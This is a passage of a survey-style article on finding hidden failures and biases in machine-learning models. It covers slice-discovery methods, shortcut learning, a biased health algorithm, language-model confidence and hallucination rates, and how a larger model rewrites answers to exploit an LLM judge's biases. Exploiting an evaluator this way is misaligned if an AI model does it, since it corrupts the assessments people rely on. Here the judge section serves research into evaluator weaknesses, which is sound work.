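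The comparison doesn't include the confusion matrix as a baseline, but the paper's group accuracies allow an estimate for Waterbirds. The model misclassified about 31 landbirds, of which 28 were on water, and about 84 waterbirds, of which 23 were on land. Two slices of misclassified birds, one for each class, would therefore average about 0.6 on both measures. On the second measure, that is well above the best competitor's 0.25 and not far below CB-SLICE's 0.70. The clustering helps, but much of CB-SLICE's lead probably comes from just separating the errors from the correct predictions.

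In all these comparisons, the researchers' own method got the best overall results. They may have designed the tests around the kind of failure their method finds best, or tuned it more carefully than its competitors. A method's results can depend heavily on the test. Spotlight found 79% of the blind spots in SpotCheck but almost nothing on Waterbirds.

### What people conclude from the slices

A slice is useful only if someone can draw a correct conclusion from it. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can do this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*. They trained a standard image network on COCO, without altering the data to plant errors, and used its photographs of five kinds of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object they produced four slices with Domino, four with PlaneSpot and four of random misclassified images, for 60 slices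 in total.

The participants were 15 computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each saw 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them, and three people saw each slice. For each slice, they looked at up to 20 images with the errors marked and described a group on which the model does badly. They also marked the images that fit their description and rated how hard the description was to write. This produced 180 hypotheses.

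Johnson and colleagues checked each hypothesis by using CLIP to search for photographs of the same object that fit the description, then confirming the matches by hand. They found at least 15 matches for 136 of the hypotheses and set the other 44 aside. A hypothesis counted as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on a comparison sample of the same object.

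By this standard, 35% of the hypotheses from random errors were correct, compared with 49% from PlaneSpot and 73% from Domino. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. That result is probably a little less certain than it looks, because the analysis treated the 136 hypotheses as independent, although up to three came from the same slice. However, the same four researchers had earlier proposed PlaneSpot, so they had no obvious reason to favour Domino.

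About two thirds of the patterns people found by looking at random errors were wrong. This figure matters most to a developer who opens a folder of mistakes and looks for a pattern. Even a correct hypothesis shows only that the model does worse on a group, not why. All three people who saw one of PlaneSpot's slices concluded that the model did badly on broccoli on pizza, but the cause may be that other toppings hide the broccoli, rather than that the model relies on a shortcut.

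The percentages also depend on how the researchers found the matching photographs. CLIP prefers clear, typical views. The model recognised the broccoli in 88% of the 100 photographs that best fit "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all the broccoli photographs. Johnson and colleagues therefore used CLIP to choose the comparison sample as well, and reported two alternatives:

| How they checked the hypotheses | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
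|---|---|---|---|
| Main method | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Comparison with all photographs of the object | 20% | 41% | 53% |
| The same comparison, with a search that looks for what sets the described group apart | 48% | 67% | 89% |

The order is the same each time, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

### Coherent slices and wrong conclusions

People found the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe than random errors. Their descriptions fit an average of about 13 of the 20 images in these slices, compared with 8.8 for random errors. But a better fit did not make a hypothesis more likely to be correct. Of the hypotheses from Domino and PlaneSpot, 61% were correct, as were 60% of those that fit at least 15 images. The correlation between fit and correctness was only 0.06.

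Johnson and colleagues suggest that the methods themselves cause this by picking out the failures from groups on which the model usually does well, as in the zebra example. This is a serious problem for evaluations that judge a method by whether its slices look coherent. It also means a good fit between a description and its slice is no reason for developers to trust the description more.

All three viewers reached the same conclusion for only 25% of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, and each reached a different one for 30%. A developer who inspects a slice alone will therefore often settle on an explanation that a colleague wouldn't have chosen. Johnson and colleagues point out that this disagreement can be useful, because a team could collect several hypotheses about a slice and discuss them. The developer could then test each one on the model.

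### Do planted failures resemble natural ones?

Plumb and colleagues leave this question open, but their experiments give reasons for doubt. They tried two gentler ways of creating blind spots in SpotCheck, each on 50 networks. First, they left the images of a blind spot out of the training data, which is closer to how many real gaps arise. None of the networks developed the intended blind spots, apparently because they learned enough from the other images to recognise the square anyway. Random label errors also worked less well. 36 networks learned the blind spots when half of the labels in them were wrong, but only five did when 30% were wrong, the highest rate in the Domino benchmark.

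SpotCheck's blind spots are unusually severe because the model is wrong about nearly every image in them, so a method that uses the model's confidence can easily separate these images from the rest. This may partly explain why PlaneSpot did so well on SpotCheck and so badly on the Domino benchmark, where a slice needed an accuracy gap of only 10 points. The correlation slices in the Domino benchmark are more realistic, since the model learns the correlation from its training data, as it would with a real shortcut.

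Planted failures must also involve something the dataset records. Yu and colleagues object that testing methods this way depends on the quality of the annotations and can overlook other failures. They propose judging slices by manifold compactness instead, which needs no group labels and ranks the four methods in almost the same order as precision does. However, their method maximises compactness directly, so its high score on that measure is weak evidence for the method. Given the results of the human study, a compact slice could still mislead the person who reads it.

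### Tests of confident errors

None of these studies uses a confidence threshold to select high-confidence errors and then compares them with other errors. In the human study, Johnson and colleagues picked the random errors without regard to confidence, so those errors varied in confidence.

The best evidence that confidence helps comes from the tuning of PlaneSpot. Its discovery rate was 57% with no weight on confidence and 95% with a small weight. But that was in SpotCheck, where low confidence in the true class is almost enough to identify the blind spots. The improvement would probably be smaller for a natural failure, where the model still gets many of the images right.

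Yu and colleagues come closest to testing confident errors directly. They compared MCSD's slices with the examples that had the highest loss, which are the most confident errors when there are two classes. They used CelebA, with hair colour as the label, and BDD100K, a set of driving scenes in which a model had to locate pedestrians and traffic lights.

| Images | What the highest-loss examples had in common | What MCSD's slice had in common |
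|---|---|---|
| Blond people | No clear pattern | Men |
| People who are not blond | Women with brown hair, or with blond hair and a wrong label | Women in photographs with a vintage look |
| Pedestrians and traffic lights | Hardly any pattern | Night scenes |

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to recognise a bias by reading through the most confident errors, but the evidence is limited because the researchers judged the patterns themselves, from a few randomly chosen images per slice. The result for blond people is still plausible. In *Just Train Twice*, blonde women far outnumbered blond men among the errors, so men would be easy to overlook in an unsorted list.

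A more direct test would adapt the human study. Researchers would show one group random errors and another group only confident errors, after removing mislabeled photographs from both sets. They would then check both groups' hypotheses on new photographs.

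## Which biases leave no trace in validation errors?

The failures planted in the previous section's tests produced errors in the data the methods searched. But a real bias may produce no errors in the available data, or errors that look ordinary, and in those cases a better search method doesn't help.

### The validation set shares the shortcut

In the worked example, 5% of the waterbird photographs showed land, and the model was confidently wrong on 24 of those 50, or 48%. Suppose instead that only 0.1% of waterbird photographs show land. If the 48% stays the same, a random photograph of a waterbird produces one of these errors with probability

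0.001 × 0.48 = 0.00048

and the probability that 1,000 random photographs contain no such error is

(1 − 0.00048)^1000 ≈ 0.62.

The developer would therefore probably see no such errors. Two or more, the minimum needed to suggest a pattern, would appear only about 8% of the time. The model's error rate on waterbirds on land might well be higher than 48% after it saw so few exceptions in training, but even if it misclassified every one, the validation set would contain no such birds 37% of the time.

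Enlarging the random sample is a slow way to find the bias. It takes about 6,200 photographs for a 95% chance of at least one such error, and 50,000 to expect the 24 that made the pattern obvious. Choosing photographs of waterbirds on land would be far quicker, but the developer would have to suspect the background already. Outside testers may choose different photographs, which is one argument for an external audit. The bias can still matter a great deal in use. On a farm where half the waterbirds stand on land, the same model would be confidently wrong about 24% of all the waterbirds there.

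In *WASP*, Păduraru, Bărbălau and colleagues (2024) found what seem to be shortcuts of this type in a CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet. The model was 82.4% accurate on ImageNet's validation set, which has about 50 images per class. Their method, explained below, suggested that the model treats firefighters as evidence for "fire truck". ImageNet has no class for firefighters, so they used an image generator to make 1,000 pictures of firefighters with a peafowl, which does have a class, and did the same for two other suspected shortcuts.

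| Generated picture | Correct answers | Shortcut's class | Answers naming that class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | 100.0% | Fire truck | 0.0% |
| Peafowl with firefighters | 5.3% | Fire truck | 93.4% |
| Bernese mountain dog | 99.8% | American lobster | 0.0% |
| The same breed near shrimp and pasta | 10.6% | American lobster | 37.2% |
| Mexican hairless dog | 47.5% | Crossword | 0.0% |
| The same breed on the lap of a man reading a newspaper | 0.9% | Crossword | 36.6% |

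The model's errors on the peafowl were mostly confident, since it gave "fire truck" an average probability of 78.9%. Accuracy may have fallen partly because the scene is crowded and the animal is smaller, but that doesn't explain why the wrong answer was nearly always "fire truck". Păduraru and colleagues had to check the generated pictures by hand and tested only a few suggestions, so the results don't show how often the method's suggestions are right.

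They gave the same pictures to other networks trained on ImageNet. In a selection of ten, all were 100% accurate on the peafowl alone, but their accuracy with firefighters present ranged from 4.6% to 81.5%. Ordinary pictures of peafowl could not have revealed that difference.

### The labels carry the bias

A label that measures the wrong thing can make a harmful prediction look right, whereas random label errors make a good prediction look wrong.

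*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studies a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. This extra care is meant for the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicts each patient's healthcare costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

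The team had the algorithm's risk scores, the data behind them and the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified for the programme automatically. For those above the 55th, the patient's doctor considered whether the programme would help. The team's test for bias was whether

E[Y | R, White] = E[Y | R, Black]

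where R is the risk score and Y is an outcome. In words, Black and White patients with the same score should have the same outcome on average.

Whether the algorithm's racial bias shows up in validation errors depends on the outcome used to validate it. The algorithm predicts cost well, and *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, a later study of the same problem, describes its cost predictions as equally good for Black and White patients. But it fails when the outcome is health. At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients.

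The averages for the whole sample help to explain this:

| Average per patient per year | White | Black | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active chronic illnesses | 1.20 | 1.90 | +58% |
| Cost of care | $7,540 | $8,442 | +12% |
| Outpatient visits | 4.94 | 4.31 | −13% |
| Emergency visits | 0.19 | 0.35 | +84% |

Black patients were much sicker but cost only slightly more. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this to unequal access to care, which lowers spending on Black patients at a given level of illness. The algorithm learned that relationship correctly. Of two equally ill patients, one might see specialists regularly and cost $10,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $7,000. A model that predicts both figures exactly has made no error, yet it ranks the first patient as needier. No confidence threshold or clustering method can find this bias, because the harmful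 predictions match their labels.

To estimate the harm, the team simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients being exchanged were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%. The team measured need by counting chronic conditions, which is imperfect because a diagnosis also requires seeing a doctor. Patients with less access to care probably have more undiagnosed illness, so the true gap may be larger.

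A developer can find this problem only by comparing the predictions with a second outcome that is closer to the real goal. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* presents AEquity, a method that compares candidate labels before anyone trains a full model. The test used 1,024 patients, half of them Black, and three labels: active chronic conditions, avoidable costs and total costs. The study reports that a sample of this size, 3% of the available data, was enough to identify the least biased label. Someone still has to propose the alternative labels and record each patient's race.

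### Right answers and equal error rates

A shortcut that leads to the right answer also produces no validation errors. If a model detects a collapsed lung by recognizing the chest drain used to treat it, its answer for a treated patient counts as correct.

A model can also use a shortcut and still be right on examples where the shortcut is misleading. Suppose it gives "waterbird" an average probability of 0.99 for waterbirds on water and 0.65 for waterbirds on land, and the probability is always above 0.5. It classifies all of these birds correctly, but the background clearly affects its confidence. With worse photographs, the probability might fall below 0.5 for many of the waterbirds on land. A developer could detect the shortcut by comparing the model's confidence in its correct answers across backgrounds, which requires knowing the background of each image.

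With three or more classes, a model can make equally many errors on two groups and still treat them differently. Albuquerque, Schrouff and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Model Bias Requires Characterizing its Mistakes*, give the example of a model that guesses people's occupations from pictures. It is equally accurate for male and female doctors, but it mistakes the women for nurses and the men for surgeons. Here is a version with invented numbers:

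| True doctors | Called doctor | Called nurse | Called surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 women | 80 | 18 | 2 |
| 100 men | 80 | 2 | 18 |

Accuracy is 80% for both male and female doctors, so worst-group accuracy doesn't reveal the bias, and "female doctors" would not count as a slice under the definition based on lower accuracy. But sorting the errors by predicted class would show that 90% of the doctors misclassified as nurses were women. This type of bias can't occur with only two classes, because each class then has only one possible wrong label.

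SkewSize, the metric that Albuquerque and colleagues propose, starts by measuring how strongly the predictions depend on the group. For each true class it computes a standard statistic called Cramér's V:

V = √(χ² / (N × d)), with χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

The sum runs over the cells of a table like the one above. The expected counts are those we would see if gender made no difference, N is the number of people, and d is 1 when there are two groups. In this example, each of the four "nurse" and "surgeon" cells has an expected count of 10 and an observed count that differs from it by 8, so χ² = 4 × 64/10 = 25.6 and V = √(25.6/200) ≈ 0.36. V is 0 if the predictions are unrelated to gender and 1 if they are completely tied to it. Albuquerque and colleagues call values from 0.1 to 0.3 small, from 0.3 to 0.5 medium and above 0.5 large.

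They applied it to BLIP-2, a family of models that answer questions about images, using generated pictures of men and women in various occupations. The gap here is the difference between a model's average accuracy and its accuracy on the group where it does worst.

| Occupation | Accuracy | Gap (points) | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterinarian | 79.1% | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Writer | 80.2% | 0.6 | 0.26 |
| Biologist | 15.1% | 0.7 | 0.25 |
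| Doctor | 90.3% | 7.3 | 0.29 |
| Nurse | 51.7% | 35.8 | 0.73 |
| Philosopher | 34.9% | 34.7 | 0.93 |

The first three rows show the cases that accuracy would miss. Their effects are real but small by the paper's own scale, while the large effects occur in occupations where the accuracy gap was already obvious. The pictures may also introduce bias. If the image generator tends to draw female doctors in nurses' clothes, some of the mistakes are due to the generator.

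To compare whole models, SkewSize summarises the values of V for all the classes by their skewness:

SkewSize = Σ (Vᵢ − V̄)³ / [Σ (Vᵢ − V̄)²]^(3/2)

SkewSize can give two models the same score even when one is far more biased, because skewness doesn't change if the same amount is added to every value. A high score is supposed to be good, because it means that most classes have a low V and a few have a high one. But four classes with V of 0, 0, 0 and 0.4 get a SkewSize of 0.58, and so do four with 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. The values for individual classes are therefore a better guide than SkewSize.

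SkewSize also tests only for a bias that somebody already suspects, because it requires a group label for each example. Albuquerque and colleagues note that it detects an association between the group and the predictions, which doesn't prove that one causes the other.

### The data may not show which feature is the shortcut

Everything so far assumes that a developer who sees the relevant errors can tell the shortcut from the real feature. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that the data alone can't distinguish the two. In its example, each image of a digit has two features, shape and colour, and one of two labels. The images come from two environments, which are sets of data collected under different conditions, such as at two hospitals. The images are pooled in equal numbers, and the record of which environment each came from is lost.

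In the pooled data, shape and colour both match the label in 63.75% of the images. Only the shape matches in 11.25%, only the colour in 21.25% and neither in 3.75%. Two different processes produce exactly these figures:

| | Shape matches the label | Colour matches the label |
|---|---|---|
| Process A, first environment | 75% | 80% |
| Process A, second environment | 75% | 90% |
| Process B, first environment | 80% | 85% |
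| Process B, second environment | 70% | 85% |
| Either process, pooled | 75% | 85% |

In process A, shape determines the label, apart from 25% noise, and colour is a shortcut whose strength varies. In process B, colour determines the label, apart from 15% noise, and shape is the shortcut.

Suppose a developer examines a model that uses only colour. It is wrong on 15% of the images, and in three quarters of those errors the shape matches the label. Processes A and B both produce this list of errors. Under process A, the model should use shape instead, as the errors suggest, but under process B colour is the right feature and the errors are just noise. If the environments were recorded, the developer could see which feature's link to the label stays constant across them.

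Lin and colleagues prove that such an alternative exists for data of this kind in general, not just for this example. They also trained several methods on images from each process and tested them on new images in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time:

| Method | Knows the environments | Accuracy if shape is real | Accuracy if colour is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
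| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL uses a biased model to infer the environments, and IRM searches for features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. EIIL succeeded when shape was the real feature but failed badly when colour was. This inference depends on a built-in assumption about which feature a biased model will learn, which the data can't confirm.

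Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, infers the environments from extra information about each example, such as the time or place of a photograph. This information must add nothing about the label once the real features are known, and the strength of every shortcut must vary with it. In a test on CelebA, the label was whether a person is smiling and the shortcut was gender. Worst-case accuracy was 47.6% with ordinary training and 67.3% with ZIN, which used seven other annotations, such as "young" and "eyeglasses", as the extra information. With only one of them, ZIN did no better than ordinary training. IRM reached 75.0% when it had the gender labels.

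Kusner and Loftus (2020) make a similar point about discrimination in *The long road to fairer algorithms*. Records from a visa office that considers religion can look identical to records from one that doesn't, so an investigator also needs experiments or expert knowledge.

Developers often have such knowledge. They know, for example, that a beak is part of a bird and a lake is not, and the theorem doesn't stop someone who can use that knowledge. It is a bigger problem for fully automatic methods, and for tasks where even experts don't know which features matter.

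### Searching with less help from the errors

Four methods are designed to extract more information from the available errors or to work without them. All four treat the recorded labels as correct, so none would find the bias in the health algorithm.

Vitry and colleagues break a network's activations on small image patches into about ten recurring patterns, or concepts, for each class. For every misclassified image, they use the gradient to compute how the activations would have to change to correct the answer, take one step in that direction, and record which concepts appear or disappear.

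A shortcut should tend to appear when the step corrects an image the model wrongly left out of the class, and to disappear when it corrects one the model wrongly included. The bias score averages these two net rates. For example, if a "bamboo" concept appears in 60% of the landbirds the model missed and disappears in 70% of the waterbirds it called landbirds, with no changes the other way, its score is 0.65. Vitry and colleagues treat scores above 0.55 as signs of bias. On Waterbirds, the image patches that most strongly activated concepts above this threshold were mostly background.

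The method identifies suspect concepts that a developer can remove from the model's activations without retraining. Removing them raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8% on Waterbirds and from 43.4% to 53.8% on CelebA, while removing the same number of random concepts had little effect on average. But the method needs enough errors to analyse, and it works best if the shortcut fits into a small patch of the image. Gender is spread over the whole face, and on CelebA the concept the method found seemed to be the shape and length of people's hair.

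**ShortcutProbe.** Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, look for features shared by examples of different classes that get the same prediction. If a model calls both a real waterbird and a landbird on a lake "waterbird", what the two images have in common may be the shortcut. The method works in three steps:

1. It sorts the held-out examples of each class by loss, splits them into two halves and keeps the most confident predictions from each. The high-loss half stands in for the errors, so the method can run even if the model makes none.
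2. It searches the embedding for a small set of directions that is enough to reproduce the model's predictions, right or wrong, while staying close to the original embeddings.
3. It retrains the last layer so that these directions no longer predict the label.

ShortcutProbe reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.8% on Waterbirds and 83.4% on CelebA without using group labels, even for tuning. AFR, tuned in the same way on the same data, reached 88.7% and 77.8%. On Waterbirds, ShortcutProbe benefited most from confident predictions, as long as enough of them remained. This is some of the more direct evidence that confidence helps, although the examples included both correct answers and errors. Using training images instead of held-out ones brought almost no improvement, because the model already classified most of the training images correctly.

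The improvement is weaker evidence that the directions are shortcuts. On a set of chest X-rays, Zheng and colleagues found that even random directions helped, though less than learned ones. Similar classes can also share legitimate features, such as the long handles of hammers and shovels. If every lake in the held-out data has a waterbird on it, there are no images of landbirds on lakes for comparison.

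In *FACTS*, Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues train a second model with heavy weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so that it learns little beyond the easiest pattern and cannot memorise exceptions. Of several penalties, they choose the one that spreads the probabilities of the true class most widely within each class, because a wide spread suggests that the model separates typical examples from exceptions. They then cluster the images of each class using the simple model's scores and the images' CLIP embeddings.

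The hardest test of FACTS had six classes of photographs and six contexts, with each context strongly tied to one class. On the training images, an ordinary network's accuracy was only 0.1 percentage points lower when the context was misleading, compared with 23 points for the simplified network. FACTS had a precision-at-10 of 0.62 in this test, and Domino had 0.27. The two methods did equally well on Waterbirds and CelebA. When the clustering used only the predicted class instead of the full scores, precision fell from 0.62 to 0.38, which means that much of the benefit came from information that a simple list of errors leaves out.

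Because the simplified model fails on examples it was trained on, a developer can also search the training set, which is usually much larger than the validation set. If 0.1% of waterbirds are on land, a training set with 50,000 waterbirds should contain about 50 on land. FACTS still needs some of these examples. It also assumes that the shortcut is easier to learn than the real feature and that no image contains more than one shortcut. Like CB-SLICE on an ordinary network, FACTS diagnoses a substitute model, so the developer has to check whether the original model uses the shortcut.

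**WASP.** Only WASP can work without any counterexamples, because it examines a model's weights instead of its answers. It starts from an embedding model such as CLIP and adds a single layer with one list of weights per class. Each list begins as the embedding of the class's name. During training on the new dataset, the weights drift towards whatever helps to predict the label, including shortcuts. WASP collects candidate phrases from captions of the training images and uses a language model to remove those that describe the class itself. It scores each remaining phrase c for class k by

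score = w_k · z_c − min_j (w_j · z_c)

where w_k is the list of weights for class k, z_c is the embedding of the phrase, and the minimum is over all the classes. The score is high if the phrase counts for class k much more than for the class it favours least. Bias-to-Text, by contrast, can only find words that are more common among misclassified images.

To test this, Păduraru and colleagues removed every bias-conflicting example from the training data of three benchmarks. They then retrained with a penalty that keeps all classes equally close to the suspected shortcuts. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

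| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.2 | 9.6 | 18.6 |
| Group DRO | 38.9 | 8.1 | 18.7 |
| Penalty on random phrases | 46.6 | 9.4 | 19.1 |
| Penalty on WASP's phrases | 57.9 | 10.4 | 31.3 |

Group DRO doesn't help here because there is no minority group to upweight. WASP's phrases improved scores on Waterbirds and CivilComments far more than random phrases did, but made almost no difference on CelebA. Even the improved scores are low, so finding a shortcut this way doesn't replace collecting counterexamples.

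WASP can find only shortcuts that appear in the captions and that the text embedding can represent. The result of Lin and colleagues also applies to it. If every waterbird in the training data is on water, the weights will drift towards both water and the birds' real features, and nothing in the data shows which is legitimate. That distinction is left to the language model that filters the phrases, and its choices are debatable. For waterbirds, the list of supposed shortcuts included "lake" and "boat", but also "swimming".

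## Does the approach work for large language models?

The methods described so far mostly need a fixed set of classes, a correct label for every example and a single number for the model's confidence. All three may be missing for a large language model, which writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can phrase the same answer in thousands of ways. For many requests, such as a summary or a decision about a loan, nobody has recorded a right answer, and there may not be one. The model's "confidence" can also mean several things.

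### Three measures of confidence

A language model's closest equivalent to a classifier's confidence is token probability. The model gives every token a probability, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. Long answers therefore score low. For example, twenty tokens at 0.95 each give 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. Researchers often take the T-th root for an answer of T tokens, which gives 0.95 in this example. Neither number is the probability that the answer is correct, because the model may divide its probability among several wordings of the same answer.

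A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or ask the same question many times and measure how often the most common answer comes up. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that confidence measures are not interchangeable, since a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, or the reverse.

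Stated confidence varies widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and computed each model's Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% gives 0.1875. The two best models scored 0.103, but five scored worse than guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. The score also depends on how many questions a model gets right. A model that is right 83% of the time and always states 83% scores 0.14, although its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

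On research mathematics, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's stated confidence was much too high. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had the model choose open problems that it rated at least 50% likely to resolve. Its average estimate was 62%, but it resolved 10% of them. It tended to give higher estimates to the problems it resolved, so its estimates were more useful for ranking problems than as probabilities.

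Agreement among repeated answers has a similar weakness. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) uses 265,000 answers that 53 members of a graduate computer science course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, now an old family, with 50 answers per question. In 77% of the results on GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time. That answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, compared with an error rate of 52% over all the results, so high agreement barely reduced the risk of error. In a smaller check on Claude Opus 4.7, the error rate was 42% overall and 36% at high agreement.

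These repeated errors are bad for users but useful for finding biases. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who tested it, so random slips are an unlikely explanation. The order of the options was part of the cause. GPT-4.1 chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever answer was there. Models from different companies also shared errors. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and picked the same wrong option on 10 of them, when about five would be expected by chance. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right, although Ding notes that some of the questions may have faulty answer keys.

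Token probabilities can be too extreme for a threshold to be useful. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) tested whether language models could spot errors in medical reports, and nearly all the models' probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Further training can improve calibration. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) measured confidence by averaging the stated confidence of the answers that agreed with the majority. Training on calibration reduced the average gap between this confidence and accuracy from 17.6 to 9.7 percentage points on familiar kinds of question, and from 30.5 to 18.2 on unfamiliar ones.

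Models also vary widely in how often they give a wrong answer instead of saying they don't know. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures this rate on factual questions that a model fails to answer correctly. *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026), a blog post from June, lists rates of 28% for GLM-5.2, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 86% for GPT-5.5 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. By November, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 4.2% on an updated version of the test, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026). The two versions may not be comparable, but a model with so few wrong answers would leave far fewer errors to search for biases.

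The answer keys need checking too. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, found 16 reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible.

### Asking an annotator whether errors match

A developer who has some real errors still has to group them. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) starts from a single mistake. When asked whether London or Montreal is further north, GPT-5 wrongly answered "Montreal". Perhaps the model associates cold places with the north, so a good next question is whether someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go north or south. GPT-5 also got this wrong, answering "South". An annotator then confirms that the second answer is an error of the same kind.

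To automate this, the method trains a small classifier to predict whether an example belongs to the slice. In each round, it picks examples for the annotator to check, adds the answers to its training data and retrains. The best rule for picking examples was uncertainty sampling, based on the slice classifier's uncertainty rather than the model's own, because borderline cases are the most informative about which examples fit the pattern.

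The team tested the method on online comments labelled for toxicity, using recorded attributes of the comments in place of the annotator. The slice classifier received either the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B or a sparse version of them, which a second network produces by converting the activations into a long list of features, most of them zero. The table gives the best results for comments that carry the reaction "disagree".

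| Input | Slice classifier | Membership labels used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Neural network | 250 of 12,504 (2%) | 85.8% |
| Activations | Linear | 3,500 (28%) | 81.0% |
| Sparse features | Neural network | 1,460 of 12,416 (12%) | 82.2% |
| Sparse features | Linear | 1,000 (8%) | 83.0% |

Zhang and colleagues summarise the requirement as 2% to 10% of the available labels, although two of these four results took more. The neural network that needed only 250 labels required careful tuning. Slices defined by identity, such as comments about women or Christians, were easier. A few hundred labels were enough for high accuracy, probably because such comments share words. Comments with the reactions "disagree" or "sad" have less in common, and a linear classifier improved little on them with fewer than 1,000 labels.

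Accuracy is a lenient measure for this task. If 80% of the comments lay outside a slice, a classifier that always answered "no" would be 80% accurate. The slices were also predefined attributes, not necessarily ones on which the model did badly. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can trace a suspected pattern with little effort, but someone must first notice two matching errors.

### Finding the biases of a judge

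Researchers often use a language model as a judge, which compares two answers and picks the better one. If one of the answers is objectively correct, the judge's mistakes are easy to collect. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, use them to build up a list of biases, starting from seven known ones:

1. A larger model, called the teacher, rewrites the worse answer in each pair to appeal to a bias on the list, such as a preference for long answers. It tries to leave the conclusion unchanged.
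2. The judge picks an answer from each pair and explains its choice. BiasScope keeps the wrong choices and has the judge explain them again in more depth, which tends to bring out further faulty reasoning.
3. The teacher reads the explanations, names the bias behind each mistake and merges duplicates.
4. To test a new bias, the teacher rewrites the worse answers in a separate dataset, JudgeBench, to appeal to it. The bias joins the list if the judge's error rate is higher than on the original answers.
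5. The process starts again with the longer list, for up to four rounds.

The biases it found include a tendency to overvalue new or unusual information and a preference for answers that match a source's wording exactly, even when other answers are equally good. The table shows four of the seven judges, all of them fairly small open models. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%.

| Judge | Biases accepted | Error rate on original pairs | Average error rate after rewriting |
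|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48 | 48.6% | 53.1% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 29 | 41.7% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19 | 37.7% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14 | 36.9% | 42.7% |

Across all seven judges, the error rate rose by an average of 6.9 percentage points. The largest rise, 11.1 points, was in mathematics, where the judges had originally done best.

The number of accepted biases is less reliable than the overall rise. Step 4 accepts any increase, however small, so a bias with no effect would pass about half the time. UNMASK, however, corrected for all 516 of its tests. The averages also cover only the biases that passed. A rewrite by a much larger model may be more persuasive regardless of the bias it targets. A comparison with neutral rewrites could have checked this.

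Lai and colleagues checked two other explanations. The rewriting rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one, as the share of "worse" answers that matched the correct answer rose only from 6.6% to 8.5%. Length is a more serious concern. On a second dataset, rewriting raised LLaMA's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but the rate fell to 27.9% when the team cut the rewritten answers to their original length. Cutting off the end of an answer can also remove whatever made it persuasive, so this doesn't prove that length caused most of the rise. Still, the only part of the rise that length clearly can't explain is the remaining 3 percentage points.

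The biases were still useful for making a harder test. The team took ten of them, wrote 6,200 variants of the JudgeBench pairs and kept those that another model, Qwen3-32B, misjudged in both orders. After human review, 1,178 remained. Four of five strong models did no better than guessing on these. GPT-4o was wrong on 74.7% of them, and Doubao-Seed-1.6 on only 20.4%. The ten biases came from the smallest judge, so a small model can reveal weaknesses that larger ones share. But the test includes only pairs that Qwen3-32B misjudged, so these results don't show how often the judges err in ordinary use.

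### Decisions without a right answer

Nobody can list a model's errors on loan applications without a record of who should have received a loan. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, look instead for details that change a model's decision without appearing among its reasons. They tested seven models on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. The models reasoned in writing and then answered yes or no. The search works as follows:

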